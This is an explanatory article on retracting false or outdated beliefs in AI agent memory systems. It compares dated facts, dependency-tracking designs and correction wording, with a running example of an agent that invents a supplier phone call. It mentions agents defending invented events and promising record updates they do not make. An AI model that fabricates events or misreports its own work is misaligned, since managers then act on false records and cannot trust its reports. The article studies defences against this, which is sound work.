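Suppose Monday's call and an email from the supplier each give the agent reason to believe that the valves will ship on Friday. If the manager withdraws the call as evidence, the agent still believes the Friday date because the email supports it. If the call was the only reason, the agent stops believing the date and anything that depended only on it.

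The system also rejects circular support. The agent's schedule mentions the call, but the schedule exists only because of the call, so the system doesn't accept it as a reason to keep the call. The agent in the earlier example, which counted one claim three times, lacked this protection.

In 1986, Johan de Kleer developed a version that, according to *MemShift* (2026), labels each belief with the sets of assumptions it depends on. In both systems, a program supplied the reasons for beliefs in a formal notation. A language model agent has sentences instead, so the dependencies between beliefs must be inferred from them.

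### Dated facts

A simpler approach is to date each fact and mark it as superseded when a newer one replaces it. Graphiti, the software behind the memory product Zep, works roughly like this. The older fact stays in the store, which is useful when someone asks about the past.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested a more elaborate version that combines dates with dependencies. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, PACMI marks the Sydney address as superseded and the restaurant tips that depended on it as needing verification. The Sydney address is still the right answer to "Where did I live last year?" PACMI answered all 100 questions about the past correctly. A system that rewrote old memories in place answered 42 correctly, because it had overwritten the information it needed.

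Unlike an old address, which was once correct, an invented call never happened. If the software marks the call as superseded, an agent asked "Who did we phone that week?" may still list the supplier. The store needs separate dates for when an event happened and when the store listed it as true. The invented call has no date of the first kind, but its entry could read "listed as true from Tuesday until the following Monday", which keeps a record of the mistake without presenting the call as something the company did.

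MemTX has separate labels for superseded and revoked records. PACMI's software also has a state that removes a record from retrieval, but its tests never used that state. The tests covered facts that had changed, so they provide little evidence about correcting memories of events that never occurred.

### Withdrawing what depended on a failed belief

Dates also fail when a correction and its consequences have no words in common. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software publishing. A library passes a security check because a model it uses has passed, and that model passed because its signing key was valid. Weeks later, a user mentions that the key has been revoked. The record "the library passed" doesn't mention the key, so nothing in the user's message contradicts it, but the library is no longer safe to publish.

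Their system, Tether, applies Doyle's idea in three steps:

1. When the agent records that something passed a check, the memory writer also records exactly what that result depends on. The information is usually in the conversation at that point.
2. When something fails, the writer records only that failure.
3. Each time the agent consults its memory, the software follows the links. If anything a result depends on has failed, the agent sees the result as unsettled and has to check again.

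The researchers tested this in long simulated histories, where an agent had to publish objects that were sound and hold back those that were failing. The table covers failures upstream of the object.

| Memory | Failing objects published | Checks per object, all objects |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, no links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Graphiti, with dated facts | 9% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw every result after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
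| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| No memory, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |

Graphiti's 9% makes its memory look better than it is, because the agent rechecked most objects anyway. Graphiti had invalidated only 90 of the 184 stored facts that listed a now-failed object as having passed. When the researchers told agents to rely on memory in a smaller test, the agent using Graphiti published 26% of the failing objects, compared with 12% for the agent using Tether.

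Outcomes also depended on whether the agent had to follow the links itself. When the researchers gave it the records behind each result and left the reasoning to it, the agent published 2.6% of the failing objects, and the prompts grew by more than half.

Tether often fails when the link between a result and its dependency is missing. In the main test, each dependency appeared in the same conversation as the result it supported, and the writer recorded nearly all the links. When the dependency came up two checking sessions after the result, the writer recorded only 66% of the links, and the agent published 22% of the failing objects. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link was missing, but only 1 of 370 when the chain was complete. A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, published 30% even in the main test. About half of those were published because links were missing, and the rest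 because the model had never recorded the failure.

Following links takes almost no time by comparison. When given correct dependencies, the verifier in *Grounded Continuation* (2026) found every affected statement in two sets of tests. A retraction took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

PACMI's results are less encouraging about links. The researchers supplied all the dependencies by hand, and turning off the step that follows them raised errors only from 3 to 11 in 300 questions, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.057). But each case had just six old memories and the model could see five records at a time, so it usually had the new evidence in view. Removing PACMI's check for questions that assume something outdated had a larger effect, raising errors on those questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. For the purchasing agent, one such question would be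 "When they phoned, did they mention the invoice?"

Every record in the Tether tests was true when the agent wrote it, and the outdated facts in PACMI were also once true. No one has tested whether agents would retract an invented event as reliably, especially one they are defending.

### One invented call, three corrections

In this invented example, the agent writes "I spoke to the supplier on Monday. They expect to ship on Friday." The software summarizes this. Relying on the summary, the agent orders gaskets by express delivery to arrive with the valves and writes a plan to start assembly the following Tuesday. The memory store also contains a record of a real call to the same supplier in March. The manager then discovers that Monday's call never happened.

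| | Delete the sentence | Append a correction | Retract with dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | Gone, with no trace of the mistake | Still there, with a correction later in the record | Marked as an event that never happened |
| The summary | Still reports the call | Still reports the call | Out of use until someone rebuilds it |
| The gasket order | Stands, with its original reason missing | Stands | Flagged for cancellation, or for the manager if it is too late |
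| The plan | Still assumes Friday | Still assumes Friday unless the agent makes the connection | Reopened, with the shipping date unknown |
| The real call in March | Kept | Kept | Kept, because nothing links it to Monday |
| How the false call could return | The software reads the summary or plan and stores it again | A search finds the summary but not the correction | Through a copy that nobody linked to the claim |

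Deleting a false memory leaves more of its effects in place than other corrections do, even though it looks the most thorough. It also makes the remaining records harder to understand. For example, a manager who later asks why the company paid for express gaskets will find no answer. Appending a correction keeps the history, but the agent has to retrieve the correction, connect it to the plan and act on it every time.

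Retraction starts at the claim and follows the links to the summary, then the order, then the plan. MemTX revokes beliefs and takes summaries out of use until someone can rebuild them from sound sources. If an action is reversible, MemTX records that somebody must reverse it, and otherwise it reports that the damage has already happened. MemTX doesn't reverse actions itself, so a person or another program still has to cancel the gasket order.

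In 24 tests with refund decisions, MemTX was the only one of nine methods that avoided every harmful refund with all five models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, another method with its own form of cascading withdrawal caused harm in 25% of cases. The researchers built the tests around the failures that MemTX was designed to prevent, so the results are better evidence that its parts work than of how much an ordinary company would gain. On the main set of 90 tasks, GPT-5.5 did about equally well with either of these two methods (76% and 78%).

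All this depends on someone having recorded where each piece of information came from. When agents in the MemTX tests copied private information into a shared summary without declaring its source, every method failed every time. Likewise, if the purchasing agent typed "valves due Friday" into a new document without recording the source, no retraction would reach it.

Rebuilding the summary can introduce a new mistake. *MemShift* points out that conventional software can safely rebuild whatever it invalidates because the same inputs always produce the same result. A language model may write a different summary each time, so the new summary should go through the same checks as any other entry.

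Retraction can also remove memories that are still true. *TRACE* (2026) first looks broadly for memories that a new fact might invalidate, then checks each against the original observations. A change of destination can invalidate advice about the old one, but a later chat about train travel doesn't cancel an existing itinerary just because the topic is the same. A cruder search for "supplier" and "call" might retract the memory of the real call in March.

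A false correction does the most damage under retraction. If the agent did phone on Monday but the manager has forgotten and says it didn't, the software withdraws a true memory, an accurate summary and a sensible plan. Withdrawals should therefore be reversible. Tether recomputes which results to withdraw each time the agent reads them, so restoring one belief restores everything that depended on it, which would not happen if those entries had been deleted.

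### How to word a correction

No published experiment seems to compare wordings for telling an agent that an event never happened, but the memory studies suggest a few rules.

A correction should be a separate message. Of the 15 failing objects that agents published with Tether in the main test, 11 had failed directly. In all 11, the user had mentioned the failure in passing while asking for something else, and the memory writer had recorded the failure without changing the old result. With the weaker Qwen model, the writer made no record of 22% of the failures mentioned in passing.

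A correction should also name the event exactly. In a test with real security advisories, users mentioned a range of affected versions in passing, and agents published two-thirds of the versions directly affected, with or without Tether's links. A correction such as "Some of what you told me about the valves was wrong" similarly leaves the agent to work out which statements were wrong.

The manager should say what is true instead, since agents repeated a lone false belief almost every time but did so much less beside a true one. Evidence should come with it, as it did in the clinical treatment trial. Finally, the manager should ask about the consequences. Put together, a correction might read:

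"Nobody phoned the valve supplier on Monday 9 November. The attached call log covers the whole day and shows no calls to them. We have no shipping date from the supplier. Please mark the call as something that never happened, and list every note, order and plan that relied on it."

The manager should then check the list against the store, since an agent can promise to update its records without doing so. A manager who isn't sure should ask what the report of the call is based on before asserting anything, because many models give up true claims too easily.

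### The person who checks can be wrong too

These designs often end with a person deciding what happened, and that person may have read the agent's summary first. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim and colleagues (2026) showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, then an AI-generated summary that was either accurate or misleading. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 84% of those who read an accurate summary later identified a key detail correctly, compared with 45% of those who read a misleading one. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian publication *Medical Insider*, reports that the effect was the same whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the summary.

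Sim's team also had language models summarise videos, and most of the summaries left out the most important event. A manager can't correct that omission unless they remember the event.

Being sceptical of AI may not be enough to resist its influence. In *First Impressions* (2026), people compared AI summaries with user reviews and mostly said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as people said it was. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied 432 people who had read an accurate account of a police incident a day earlier. In *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same team reports that two safeguards, one of them active review, gave partial protection against errors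 in an AI-generated report.

A manager who reads "Supplier contacted Monday" every morning for a week may come to remember hearing about the call at the time. The software should therefore ask what the manager remembers, then show the log, and then show the agent's account. That order follows from the eyewitness results, but nobody has tested it on people who supervise agents.

### Refusals, privacy and faulty logs

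An agent that must verify everything may get little done. In a test that allowed only one check for every two objects, an agent without memory held back 44% of the objects that were fine to publish. With Tether, it held back 1 of 279. Tether also withdraws some sound results, because it treats any newer version of an object as a reason to check again. It withdrew about 10% of the results that were still valid, and the agent had to recheck each one whenever it needed it. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* notes that strict validation can similarly block useful updates whose support is still uncertain.

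Full logs can conflict with privacy. *What should AI forget?* (2026) interviewed people who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. One of its test scenarios is a request for advice about a partner who keeps cancelling plans. A log that preserves every word so that software can check the agent also preserves that request. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) recommends that systems storing personal data limit how long they keep it and let users correct and delete both memories and the dependency links between them.

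A reasonable compromise for phone calls is for the software to keep the time, number and length of each call and delete what people said. Those records can show whether anyone phoned on Monday, but not whether the supplier promised Friday.

Logs can also be wrong. A call late on Monday evening may carry Tuesday's date if the server uses another time zone, and a system failure may leave a gap. How much a missing entry proves depends on how often the log misses real calls. Suppose the agent's reports of calls are right 80% of the time, and the log never shows a call that didn't happen. If the log misses 2% of real calls, a missing entry lowers the chance that the agent phoned from 80% to about 7%. If it misses 20%, the chance is still 44%, and the manager should ask the supplier before correcting anything.

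Tests of these designs should therefore include damaged records. The method in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) would suit this. A model rewrites parts of a transcript with plausible but different names, dates or outcomes, leaving no sign of the edits. Tether's checking tool always gave the right answer, so its tests can't show what would happen with a faulty one. The MemTX tests did include corrupted tool results. In a scripted run of its 56 hardest cases, MemTX failed six, and in four of those a corrupted result led to an irreversible action before the memory had accepted any belief for the software to check.
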